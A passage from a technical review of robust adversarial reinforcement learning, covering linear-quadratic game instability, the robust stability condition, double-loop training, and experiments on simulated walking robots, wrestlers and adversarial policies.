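| −6.6 | 54.1 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5.5 | 18.1 | −0.16 | 0.23 | 34.0 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.90 | unlimited |
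| −3.5 | −0.8 | 0.74 | 1.13 | unlimited |
| −3 | −53.7 | 0.97 | 1.35 | unlimited |

The training cost falls with each row of the table. The gain passes its equilibrium value near $K=-5.5$, but the cost against the frozen adversary has no minimum there, so the gain keeps rising. The cost drops below zero at about $K=-3.55$ and falls without limit as $K$ nears $-2.92$. Zhang and colleagues saw the gain move directly into the unstable region, again even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, provided the updates ran long enough.

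When $K$ is above $-3.78$, the controller is unstable without the adversary. At $K=-3$, a deviation of one unit grows to about 20 units after ten undisturbed steps. At $K=-4$, the controller is still stable on its own, but its cost without any disturbance is already 89.5, nearly twenty times its cost with the adversary present.

The adversary's fixed push can help or hurt depending on what the controller does. At $K=-6.6$ the controller overshoots, turning a deviation $x$ into $-0.27x$, and the adversary worsens the overshoot by adding $-0.38x$. At $K=-4$ the controller corrects too little and would leave $0.90x$ on its own. The frozen adversary still adds $-0.38x$, which now removes part of the deviation, so the controller needs less effort but depends on the adversary's push.

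The penalty on the adversary makes this worse. Because the adversary follows a fixed rule, its penalty is $13.6x^2$ at each step, whatever the controller does. When $1+K^2$ is less than 13.6, every step has a negative cost. The controller can then lower its total cost by making deviations large and long-lasting, and they last longest at the edge of instability.

So the training score improves while the controller becomes dependent on its adversary. This takes only one controller phase, without the cycling of the wind game. Another adversary phase would not fix the problem. From $K=-4$, the new adversary can raise the cost without limit, just as it could from $-4.6$, and it needs a gain of only 0.67 to do so.

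*A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (2025) gives another example of a controller that depends on the opponent it assumes. The controller had to infer the other player's rule from six data samples. A version fitted to the average estimate became unstable against an extreme rule that was still consistent with the data, while a version designed for every rule consistent with the data stayed stable.

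### The robust stability condition

Zhang and colleagues' remedy starts with a stricter test for controllers. Write $m_0=A-BK$ for the growth factor without the adversary, and $P$ for the worst-case cost factor. For this system $P$ must satisfy

$$P=Q+K^2R_u+m_0^2\,\frac{P\,R_w}{R_w-C^2P},$$

a form of the Riccati equation, which control engineers use to compute optimal costs. The robust stability condition requires the controller to be stable alone and the equation to have a non-negative solution with $R_w-C^2P>0$. In this example, that means $P$ must be below 92.16. The controller with $K=-6.6$ passes, with $P=54.1$. For $K=-4.6$ the equation has no real solution.

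When the condition holds, the adversary's problem has a finite maximum, and exactly one gain reaches it while keeping the system stable. Zhang and colleagues call the condition sufficient and almost necessary.

With one state, a simpler test is to compare the adversary's penalty for pushing the system to the edge of instability with the controller's part of the cost there. At $K=-6.6$, the edge is at $L=-4.87$, where the adversary's penalty is 49.1 and the controller's part is 44.6. Going that far would lower the total cost, which the adversary is trying to raise, so it stops earlier. At $K=-4.6$, the penalty is 12.6 and the controller's part is 22.2, so the adversary gains by pushing the system all the way to the edge.

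The square root of the controller's figure divided by the adversary's is the H-infinity norm of this system. In general, the H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which a stable system can amplify a disturbance, with the size of each signal measured as the square root of its summed squares. Here the output is the state and control effort weighted as in the cost, and the disturbance carries the weight $R_w$. With one state,

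$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R_w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+K^2R_u}}{1-|A-BK|}=\frac{\sqrt{1+K^2}}{9.6\,\big(1-|2.7+0.45K|\big)}.$$

The robust stability condition holds exactly when a norm is below 1. That norm is 1.33 at $K=-4.6$, 0.95 at $K=-6.6$ and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Only gains between −6.66 and −4.95 satisfy the condition, which is less than half of the range that is stable without an adversary. For a system with many states, an engineer can check the condition with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

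The condition covers a whole class of disturbances, not only adversaries that push in proportion to the state. The survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that a bound on the H-infinity norm guarantees stability under any modelling error whose own amplification is small enough, including errors that change over time or are nonlinear.

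### A fresh best response before every step

Starting from a robustly stable controller is not enough, because $K=-6.6$ was one and training still ruined it. The way the two players take turns has to change too. Zhang and colleagues propose a double-loop algorithm:

1. Start from a robustly stable $K$.
2. Inner loop: with $K$ fixed, train the adversary until it reaches its best response $L(K)$. Starting from $L=0$ is sufficient.
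3. Outer loop: take one step on $K$ that lowers the cost against $L(K)$.
4. Return to the inner loop.

Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which here means the ordinary gradient divided by the accumulated squared state. The step on the controller is

$$K'=K-\eta\,\nabla_K F\big(K,L(K)\big)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Sigma$ is the accumulated squared state.

From $K=-6.6$, the largest step size that the theory allows is about 0.018. One step of that size moves the gain to −5.78. The adversary's best response then changes from −2.56 to 0.40, switching direction because the controller no longer overshoots. The next step, taken against this new response, moves the gain only to −5.66, whereas a step against a frozen adversary would have exploited a push in the old direction. Over the two steps, the worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0 and then to 34.3, close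 to the equilibrium value of 34.0.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the initial controller is robustly stable and the step size is small enough, every later controller is also robustly stable and the sequence converges to $K^*$. The guaranteed rate is $O(1/N)$ after $N$ controller steps. Hu and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for an equivalent control problem. In their theorem, the rate bounds the average squared length of the update direction.

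Keeping the controller inside the robust set requires a separate proof. Without an adversary, the cost goes to infinity at the edge of stability, so any method that keeps lowering the cost also keeps the controller stable. But the worst-case cost rises only to 48.4 as $K$ approaches the edge of the robust set at −4.95, which is less than the 54.1 at the starting point of −6.6. A method that accepted any improvement could therefore move from the start to that edge, and a slightly longer step would cross it.

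The same three researchers had identified this problem in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019). Forcing an arbitrary update back into the robust set would be hard to compute for systems with many states, but they proved that the natural gradient and a related Gauss-Newton method stay inside the set on their own. The Gauss-Newton method also converges faster near the solution.

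### Repairing a bad start and taking shortcuts

An engineer who has only an ordinary stable controller can make it robust before training. Zhang and colleagues estimate the slope of the H-infinity norm by evaluating it at two nearby gains, then adjust $K$ to lower the norm until it is below 1. They tried this from $K=-4.6$, where training had failed, with a step size of 0.007. By the one-state formula above, the gain needs about 55 steps to reach the safe range. Training with one update per player in each round then converged quickly to the equilibrium.

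The repair requires measuring the norm. This is a routine calculation when the model is known, and engineers can otherwise estimate the norm from data. The simulations succeeded, but the paper leaves a theoretical guarantee for this step to future work.

The double loop takes a lot of computation because every controller step requires a fully trained adversary. Zhang and colleagues therefore also simulated schedules that need less computation. Giving the adversary one update per controller update worked well from robustly stable starts. Simultaneous updates with the same step size also worked, which surprised them. But some schedules with several adversary updates per controller update failed to converge or left the robust set, even from a robustly stable start. More adversary training is therefore not always safer if it stops short of the best response. From other starts, the schedules that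 need less computation worked only sometimes, and the researchers could not say exactly which starts are good enough.

Some learned controllers are still trained with one controller update for each adversary update. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses this schedule to train a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

### Beyond linear systems

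The proofs rely on linear dynamics. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) objected that globally linear systems are rare in practice and asked whether classical robust control would be enough when the system's matrices are known. Another regretted that the controller has to observe the full state, and a third regretted that the guaranteed convergence is slow. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper mainly because it exposes the instability and addresses it in the linear case, and expected it to inform work on nonlinear systems.

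The objection that the system is linear weakens the case for the cure more than it weakens the warning about RARL. If RARL can fail with one state, two adjustable numbers and exact gradients, then alternating between training the controller and training the adversary is not enough to guarantee success on a robot. But the example does not show how often a robot's training fails in this way. A neural network controller with limited motor force cannot produce the unlimited costs in the table, although it could still come to rely on a push from its adversary. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed the linear result among RARL's unresolved limitations.

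Theorists have since removed some of the other restrictions. In *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) prove that, for controllers that see only part of the state, a nearly flat slope implies a nearly optimal H-infinity norm within suitable bounded sets of controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) extends the double loop to systems with random noise and proves that, from a suitable start, every policy in the inner loop keeps the system stable. Both results still concern linear systems.

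*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) turns the H-infinity condition into a penalty for training neural networks. The method trains an extra network to estimate a stored quantity, similar to energy, that disturbances may raise only by a limited amount. It penalizes updates that violate this limit, for both the controller and the adversary. In tests with 100 combinations of changed masses, a simulated one-legged hopper succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent after RARL and 15 percent after ordinary training. For an inverted pendulum, the gain over RARL was much smaller, from 73 to 77 percent. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so the linear theorem has no counterpart for these controllers.

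*Taming the Adversary* also borrows from H-infinity control by training on the ratio of cost to disturbance. Its objective measures that ratio only against the current adversary, not the worst possible one, and the paper states that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee.

Another approach deals with adversaries that no controller can beat. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose adversary may choose a snowstorm and a starting speed at which every policy crashes. The paper's method learns which conditions some policy can survive and trains on the hardest of those, while continuing to explore the rest. On difficult starting conditions in simulated robot tasks, its policies stayed safe in over 50 percent more cases than those of the best earlier method. Like the robust stability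 condition, this method keeps training away from contests that the adversary is bound to win, but it restricts the adversary's choices instead of the starting controller.

The closest nonlinear counterpart to the linear guarantee comes from Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They train a neural controller together with a storage function $V$, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. For a disturbance $d$ and an output $e$, the pair must satisfy

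$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\ \le\ \gamma^2\|d_k\|^2-\|e_k\|^2$$

at every step. Adding up the steps shows that the output can exceed $\gamma$ times the disturbance only by an allowance for the starting state. A further requirement is that the state never leaves a chosen region, whatever the permitted disturbances do.

Their adversary is a search procedure instead of a second policy. It looks for combinations of state and disturbance that violate the requirements, and training corrects the controller and $V$ at those points. Training also keeps using points found earlier, so the controller is not trained only on the latest ones. After training, a separate program tries to prove that the requirements hold for every state in the region and every allowed disturbance.

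They tested the method on an inverted pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal, with disturbances of up to a tenth of the maximum torque. The program proved that the requirements hold over a region of angles and speeds with an area of 12.5, compared with 0.16 for an older technique that replaces the nonlinear parts with rough bounds. Most of the increase came from better verification, which gave an area of 8.2 before any training. Training the controller and $V$ together then enlarged the region by half.

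The search for counterexamples found no violation in a slightly larger region, of area 13.1, but the program could not prove the whole region safe. The proven gain of $\gamma=100$ is also loose, since at the largest disturbance, 0.075 newton-metres, it permits typical deviations of 7.5 in combined angle and speed, measured in radians and radians per second. Training and verification together took 32 minutes for a pendulum with two physical state variables and a controller with two more.

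## Simulated walking robots: changing the adversary after training

Robots with neural network controllers are too complex for the exact calculations that worked on the linear system, so the evidence about them comes from repeated training runs. Pinto and colleagues ran the first large set in 2017, on five machines simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They chose by hand which body parts the adversary could push on each machine. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starting weights, both with RARL and with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward of the best controller from each method.

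| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer, a chain of three links | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

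RARL's best controller outscored the baseline's best by 7 percent on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Walker2d. On the other three tasks the two methods tied or nearly tied. The best of 50 runs overstates typical performance, especially on Walker2d, where the researchers note that only a small fraction of runs produces a stable walk. They therefore also plotted the averages over all 50 runs, which were higher for RARL on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. On Hopper, RARL's results also varied much less between runs.

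"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also tested controllers trained with the standard torso mass with heavier and lighter torsos, and on floors with different friction. The ordinary controllers lost much of their reward when the friction changed, and the RARL controllers lost less. When both mass and friction varied on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL controllers earned more reward for most combinations.

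### Why the 2017 tests missed the gap within the class

Pinto and colleagues also tested the controllers against new adversaries. The RARL controllers did better than the ordinary ones. The researchers thought this was because the RARL controllers had trained against similar adversaries.

We can learn little about overfitting from this result, because the controllers compared with RARL were trained without an adversary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a RARL controller earns a reward of 3000 against its training adversary and 1500 against a new one, while an ordinary controller earns 800 against a new adversary. The RARL controller scores 700 higher than the ordinary one, even though its own reward halved when the adversary changed. To detect that drop, an experimenter has to compare the RARL controller's reward against its training adversary with its reward against a new one.

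### The joint-policy correlation matrix

The swap test makes that comparison, and Lanctot and colleagues call its table of results a joint-policy correlation matrix. In their game of laser tag, each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and earns a point by hitting the other player twice with a light beam. Swapping independently trained partners lowered the score by about a third on the smallest map and by about two thirds on two larger ones, where players see a smaller part of the map. Each table entry is an average over 100 games of 1000 steps, so luck in single games cannot explain losses of that size.

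For a controller and an adversary, the matrix supports a stronger conclusion than it does for laser tag. Suppose two training runs both reached an equilibrium, the first with the pair $(\pi_1,\nu_1)$ and reward $v_1$, the second with $(\pi_2,\nu_2)$ and reward $v_2$. No adversary can push $\pi_1$ below $v_1$, and no controller can earn more than $v_2$ against $\nu_2$. The same holds with the runs exchanged, so

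$$v_1\le J(\pi_1,\nu_2)\le v_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_2\le J(\pi_2,\nu_1)\le v_1 .$$

All four numbers must therefore be equal. If every run had reached an equilibrium, all the values in the table would be the same, apart from sampling noise. If an off-diagonal value is clearly lower than the diagonal ones, at least one of the two runs involved did not reach an equilibrium.

Laser tag does not allow this inference because it is not a zero-sum game. A player who hits the other earns a point, but the player who is hit loses none, and the scores in the table are the sum of both players' points. Two pairs of players could each be in equilibrium and still do badly when players are swapped between pairs, much as drivers who keep left would crash on a road with drivers who keep right.

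Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss with a parallel version of policy-space response oracles that has ten levels, each trained against a mixture of the policies from the levels below. The loss fell from 34.2 to 5.5 percent on the smallest map, from 62.5 to 8.2 percent on the middle one, and from 71.7 to 15.0 percent on the largest. Most of the reduction came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6 percent and five levels to 15.6 percent.

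These figures are for the full mixture of ten policies. When the players used only the top-level policy, the losses were 14.7, 27 and 11.8 percent. These were larger than the mixture's losses on two of the three maps but still far smaller than those from independent training. An engineer who can install only one network would therefore keep much of the improvement in this game.

### Swapping adversaries between ten runs

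Vinitsky and colleagues applied the swap test to simulated robots in 2020. Their adversary adds a signal to the controller's motor commands, up to a quarter of the controller's maximum. They trained on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, and repeated every training run with ten random seeds. Each run lasted 700 rounds of 100,000 simulated steps. After each round they updated the controller and the adversary together, whereas RARL trains them in turns.

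Controllers trained against a single adversary earned high rewards against that adversary (the diagonal of the table) but did very badly against an adversary from any other run. All ten adversaries had the same limit and acted on the same motors, so they all belonged to the disturbance class. By the argument above, training had not reached an equilibrium, although the logs did not show this.

The researchers then trained controllers against populations of three adversaries, a method called robustness via adversary populations (RAP). In the second swap table, these controllers kept their reward in most cells, whichever run the adversaries came from.

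The second table is weaker evidence than the first, because the adversaries from the other runs may all be weak. Each square in the second table also averages over the three adversaries from one run. If two of them did nothing and the third cut the reward by 60 percent, the square would show a drop of only 20 percent. The paper does not report training a new adversary against the finished RAP controllers, which would have been a harder test.

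Vinitsky and colleagues give a second kind of evidence that the training adversaries were not too weak. A controller trained against only weak adversaries would resemble one trained without any, so it should do no better when the robot's mass and friction change. The controllers trained against three adversaries did better than those trained without any on all three robots, clearly on Hopper and very slightly on Ant.

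### Changed masses and friction

These tests measure the gap for disturbances outside the adversary's class, since an adversary limited to a quarter of the motor range probably cannot imitate large changes in mass or friction. For Hopper, the researchers multiplied the torso's mass and all friction values by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the factors ran from 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and from 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. They chose the learning rate and other settings using the average score over these combinations, which served as the validation set.

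Another eight tests per robot, the holdout set, were not used to make that choice. In each test, some parts of the robot or the floor had the highest friction in the range and all other parts had the lowest. Domain randomisation had an advantage throughout because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the validation set covers. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

| Robot and test set | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
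|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Vinitsky and colleagues' main claim is that a single adversary does not help consistently. The table supports this better than their stronger claim that a single adversary can make a controller less robust. They cite the first row for the stronger claim, but the drop there, from 1182 to 1094, is only 7 percent, and on the Hopper holdout tests one adversary nearly doubled the reward. A population of three or five adversaries beat a single adversary by a visible margin on both Hopper sets and both HalfCheetah sets. On Ant, the adversarial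 methods were within 100 points of each other.

The appendix reports each holdout test separately and shows that the Hopper averages combine two different patterns. On five of the eight tests, the average reward was about 420 without an adversary, 1170 with one and 2190 with three, compared with 1610 for domain randomisation. On the other three tests, it was about 560 without an adversary, 500 with one and 600 with three, compared with 1680 for domain randomisation. The floor had low friction in all three of these tests, but also in one of the five where adversaries helped, so low friction alone does not explain the failure.

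The two methods therefore performed very differently on Hopper, despite their similar scores of 1598 and 1636 in the table. Domain randomisation scored between 1560 and 1710 on every Hopper test, while controllers trained against three adversaries scored between 600 and 2240. Domain randomisation was the better method on Hopper in the worst case, which is the case that training against an adversary is meant to improve.

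Controllers trained against three adversaries did not outscore those trained against one on the hardest holdout tests for HalfCheetah and Ant. On HalfCheetah, training against one adversary gave an average score of 5110, compared with 4960 for three. On Ant, the averages were 420 and 210. Both differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations, so they don't show that one adversary is better, but they do show that the advantage of three is in the average across holdout tests.

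A single adversary also made results on HalfCheetah more consistent. It barely changed the mean but reduced the standard deviation on all eight holdout tests, from about 1000 to about 450 on average. With three adversaries, the standard deviation averaged about 1260.

The Ant tests split into two groups of four. On the easier four, the average rose from 5255 without an adversary to 5555 with one and 5770 with three, and domain randomisation reached 6140. These differences are modest but regular. On the harder four, no method averaged more than 1400, and most of the standard deviations were at least half as large as the averages, so those results don't show that any method is better than the others.

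### Why more adversaries stop helping

On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried populations of up to eleven adversaries, where their machines ran out of memory. The holdout reward rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined.

In the wind game, by contrast, the average worst cost keeps falling as more adversaries join, but every adversary in that game learns its part perfectly. On the robots, the total number of simulated steps was the same for all population sizes, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. With 100,000 steps per round, a single adversary learned from all of them, each of three adversaries from about 33,000, and each of eleven from about 9,000. The researchers suspect that large populations contain poorly trained adversaries and that the controller spends its training learning to exploit them.

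They say they have not shown that this is the cause. Giving every adversary the same number of steps, regardless of population size, would test it but make training longer. The best population size also depends on the robot. On HalfCheetah, training against five adversaries worked better than training against three on both test sets.

### How domain randomisation failed on its own training range

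Domain randomisation had the lowest HalfCheetah scores in the table. It averaged 3864 on the validation set, 32 percent less than a controller trained without randomisation, even though it had trained on the exact masses and friction values in that set.

Vinitsky and colleagues looked at each combination separately and found that the controller did much better at the lowest friction values and much worse elsewhere. They relate this to the objective, which rewards only the average.

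That can't be the whole explanation, because the average was poor. The ordinary controller scored 5659 over the same range, so a network could do far better, and training had failed to maximise its objective. The researchers also blame optimisation difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah.

The practical argument for adversaries is that they did not need a carefully chosen friction range, whereas a badly chosen range made domain randomisation worse than doing nothing. EPOpt, an older method, reduces the problem by training only on the fraction of parameter values where the controller does worst.

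### Where the adversary pushes

Pinto's group found that training against one adversary makes walking robots more robust, but Vinitsky's group found that it often does not. Vinitsky's group conjectures that the results differ because the adversaries act in different places. The adversary in RARL, the Pinto group's method, pushes on selected body parts, while the Vinitsky group's adversary alters the motor commands.

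The behaviour of the trained RARL adversaries makes this plausible. Pinto and colleagues drew the forces that the Hopper's adversary had learned to apply. While the robot is in the air, the adversary pushes its foot backwards against the motion. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary's push counteracts gravity and reduces friction. The controller has in effect trained on a slippery floor, so a low-friction test may fall partly inside its disturbance class. An adversary that can only add to the motor commands cannot directly reduce the load on the foot, so the same test probably lies outside its controller's disturbance class.

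The two experiments also used different learning algorithms, different ranges of mass and friction, and different schedules for updating the two players. Pinto's table shows the best of 50 controllers under unchanged physics, while Vinitsky's shows averages over all seeds under changed physics, so the Hopper scores of 3590 and 1094 can't be used to judge which adversary is better. Vinitsky's group thanks Pinto for help reproducing RARL, but its published tables contain only the motor-command adversary. Training one and three adversaries with forces on the foot, in otherwise identical code, would show whether the location matters, but neither paper includes that experiment.

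It is also unclear why populations of adversaries help. They may approximate the mixed strategy needed in the wind game. Vinitsky and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that a larger group is more likely to include a strong adversary. If that is the reason, an engineer could train several adversaries separately and keep the best, whereas approximating a mixed strategy requires adversaries that stay different from one another. The researchers' controllers also had no memory beyond the previous action, so they could not work out during a run which adversary they were facing. The researchers suggest that a controller able to do so might also adapt better to unfamiliar physics.

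### Does the finding hold in newer tests?

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the original question. They trained controllers with RARL and several later single-adversary methods on four tasks, with five seeds each, then froze the controllers and optimised a new adversary against each one. RARL's controllers had average scores of 258 on a running walker, 153 on a hopper that has to stand, 268 on a running cheetah and 498 on a balanced pole.

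These scores can't show a gap within the class, because the paper does not list the rewards against the training adversaries beside them. It does report that controllers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 261, 119, 275 and 498 with no adversary attacking them. RARL's controllers did about as well under attack, so either they were robust or the new adversaries were weak. An attack could do serious damage on at least the balanced pole, where controllers trained with the Langevin method of Kamalaruban and colleagues averaged only 238, with a standard deviation of 180 between seeds.

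The paper describes the test as continuing to optimise an adversary. If the optimisation starts from the adversary the controller trained with, the test is easier to pass than one that starts from scratch, because small changes to that adversary may never produce a different kind of attack, as in the wind game.

Experiments that vary the strength of an attack give clearer evidence of overfitting. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further trained an existing policy against attacks of one constant strength. The resulting policies were robust at that strength but did poorly when the attack became much stronger or much weaker. Failure against a weaker attack is stronger evidence of overfitting, because an adversary with the higher limit could also have chosen the weaker attack. Drawing the strength at random during training made the policies robust over a wider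 range of strengths.

Newer work on the same kinds of robots still tunes the adversary by hand. *UACER* (2025) sets the adversary's force separately for each task and caps it to keep the controller from collapsing. Two methods may therefore score differently because one used a better-tuned adversary.

Standard benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons fairer. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected more than sixty tasks in *Robust Gymnasium*, in which a disturbance can alter what the controller observes, the commands it sends or the robot and its surroundings. They criticize the common practice of testing robust methods in one-off environments that may be overfitted to the method. Overfitting can then affect the design of a method as well as the training of a controller. A designer who tunes a method on three robots and one range of friction may end up with a method that works only there.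 On the benchmark's harder tasks, existing algorithms often fell short even with only one kind of disturbance.

Whether RARL outperforms domain randomisation depends on the robot. *RRLS* (2024), an earlier benchmark, compared worst-case rewards over ten seeds and found that domain randomisation did better than RARL except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. RARL's original experiments included all three. The HalfCheetah result is uncertain because the paper later explains why domain randomisation did better than robust methods on that robot.

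The name RARL also covers versions with different adversaries. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) compares its method with a version of RARL whose adversary sets the simulator's physical parameters instead of pushing the robot. That adversary can make the same changes that the test applies, so the score for this version is little evidence of how well RARL works with an adversary that pushes on a foot.

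In *RobustRLlib*, the largest comparison so far, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 17 robust learning methods in one library. Their RARL adversary keeps the original pushes, with up to 5 newtons on the Hopper's foot, on both of the Walker's feet, or on HalfCheetah's torso and feet. After training, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 percent at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe, and tested other robots and vehicles in similar ways. They converted all rewards to a common scale, on which 0 is usually random behaviour and 100 is a strong reference policy.

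Across all tasks, the robust methods outscored the ordinary ones by 10.3 points when the robot differed least from the one in the simulator, but by only 5.1 points when it differed most. Both groups lost reward as the difference grew. These averages cover many kinds of robust method, only a few of which use an adversary that pushes the robot.

Chen and colleagues report that RARL and domain randomisation, taken together, score 6.6 points higher than the same learning algorithms without them (95 percent interval 3.8 to 9.6). A single adversary may well contribute to that gain, but the combined figure does not show how much.

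Domain randomisation scored best of the online methods when the physics changed. It had trained on changes of up to 10 percent in gravity, body shape and motor strength, so for the walking robots only the mildest level of change fell within its training range. The comparison with RARL is still uneven, because the two methods used different learning algorithms, and the one used for domain randomisation belongs to a family that generally scored higher on walking and running tasks.

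The library's results also show that a method can do well outside its intended purpose. A controller trained against an adversary that falsifies its sensor readings did best of the online methods when the sensors were disturbed, as expected, but also when the motor commands were disturbed. Part of its lead may come from longer training, about 5 million steps compared with 2 million for RARL.

Combined changes lowered the score more than any single change. Chen and colleagues tested this controller on a Hopper with altered friction, masses and motors, occasional shoves, noisy commands and a delay of one or two control steps, and it kept less than half of its normal score. The delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over. High rewards were also misleading on a more realistic robot, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The two controllers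 with the highest rewards stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the runs with delayed commands.

These benchmarks support the broader warning from 2020 that training against one kind of disturbance gives unreliable protection against others. They do not test the remedy, because the library of Chen and colleagues includes no method that trains several adversaries at once. Its evaluation changes the physics, the signals and their timing, but does not train new pushing adversaries against the finished RARL controllers. Repeating the 2020 experiments directly would take far more simulation per controller, 70 million steps instead of 2 million, but Vinitsky and colleagues published their code and trained policies and estimated that a rerun would cost about 100 dollars in computing.

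## Simulated wrestlers and Go programs: each defence meets a new attacker

The adversaries in the robot experiments pushed on a body part or altered the motor commands, up to a limit the designer chose. In a two-player game, the disturbance is the opponent's behaviour and the rules set the limit, so the disturbance class contains every legal way of playing. If a legal opponent does better against the controller than its training opponents did, that is evidence that training left a gap within the class.

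The order of training changes too. As in the fresh-adversary test, the adversary, which researchers call an attacker, trains only against a finished, frozen controller. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) consider this setup realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a controller and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

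### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked controllers that another group had trained for contact games in the MuJoCo simulator. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line while a second humanoid blocks the way. Another is a penalty shootout. Two more are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots, in which the last robot standing wins.

The controllers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. They had therefore prepared for more than the latest opponent, and *DiffFP* (2025) compares this kind of training to fictitious play. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the controller's total. It had no access to the controller's weights and earned a reward only at the end of a run, for winning.

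In the running game, the attacker never stood up. It lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won more than 85 percent of its runs, while a normal blocker won just under half. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's position with a constant value in what the runner observed. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99 percent of the time but lost 78 percent of its runs against a normal blocker. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the attacker's success, since a motionless blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1 percent of runs.

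The attack was less reliable in sumo, where an attacker that falls loses at once. One attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of runs. The attackers trained against two other humanoid wrestlers won only 62 and 45 percent of runs. Attackers did even worse with the four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a controller is easier to attack when it observes more of its opponent's joints. However, four legs also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

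Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. In a second version of this training, each run used either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random. That runner resisted the attacker about as well and kept most of its skill against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 48 to 57 percent.

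Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each repaired runner. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had before the repair. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. They also beat the original runner, so the repair had not created this weakness.

The researchers were somewhat encouraged that the new attackers now had to make physical contact instead of confusing the runner from a distance. They proposed repeating the repair with a growing pool of opponents. The evidence for the repair and its failure comes from one game and one original controller.

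### Counting the steps a new attacker needs

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, conjectured that such repairs fail because the controller meets too few kinds of attacker. They trained controllers against populations of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Every opponent trained for 25 million steps, as many as the controller, whereas in the robot experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues each member of a larger population received less training.

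They measured a controller's robustness by how much training new attackers needed to beat it. They froze the controller, trained new attackers for up to 50 million steps, and recorded when the attackers first outscored it. This measure can distinguish between two controllers that both eventually lose.

One of their two games was the laser tag game of Lanctot and colleagues, which they made zero-sum by taking a point from the player who is hit. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average against controllers trained by self-play, and almost twice as many against a controller trained with 80 opponents. Training with 20, 40 or 60 opponents generally gave results in between, with smaller gains at the larger sizes.

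Training 80 opponents and a controller takes 81 times as many steps as training the controller alone, and this defence only about doubled the attacker's work. Czempin and Gleave argue that it can still be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power than the attacker or can limit how often an attacker plays against the controller.

The ranking also depends on when the measurement stops. Attackers trained against self-play controllers got worse on average after 20 million steps, while those trained against population-trained controllers kept improving and eventually won. This made the self-play controllers look more robust at the end of training. The researchers attribute this to unstable attacker training. A real attacker could save its best version, so the first successful attack is the more relevant figure.

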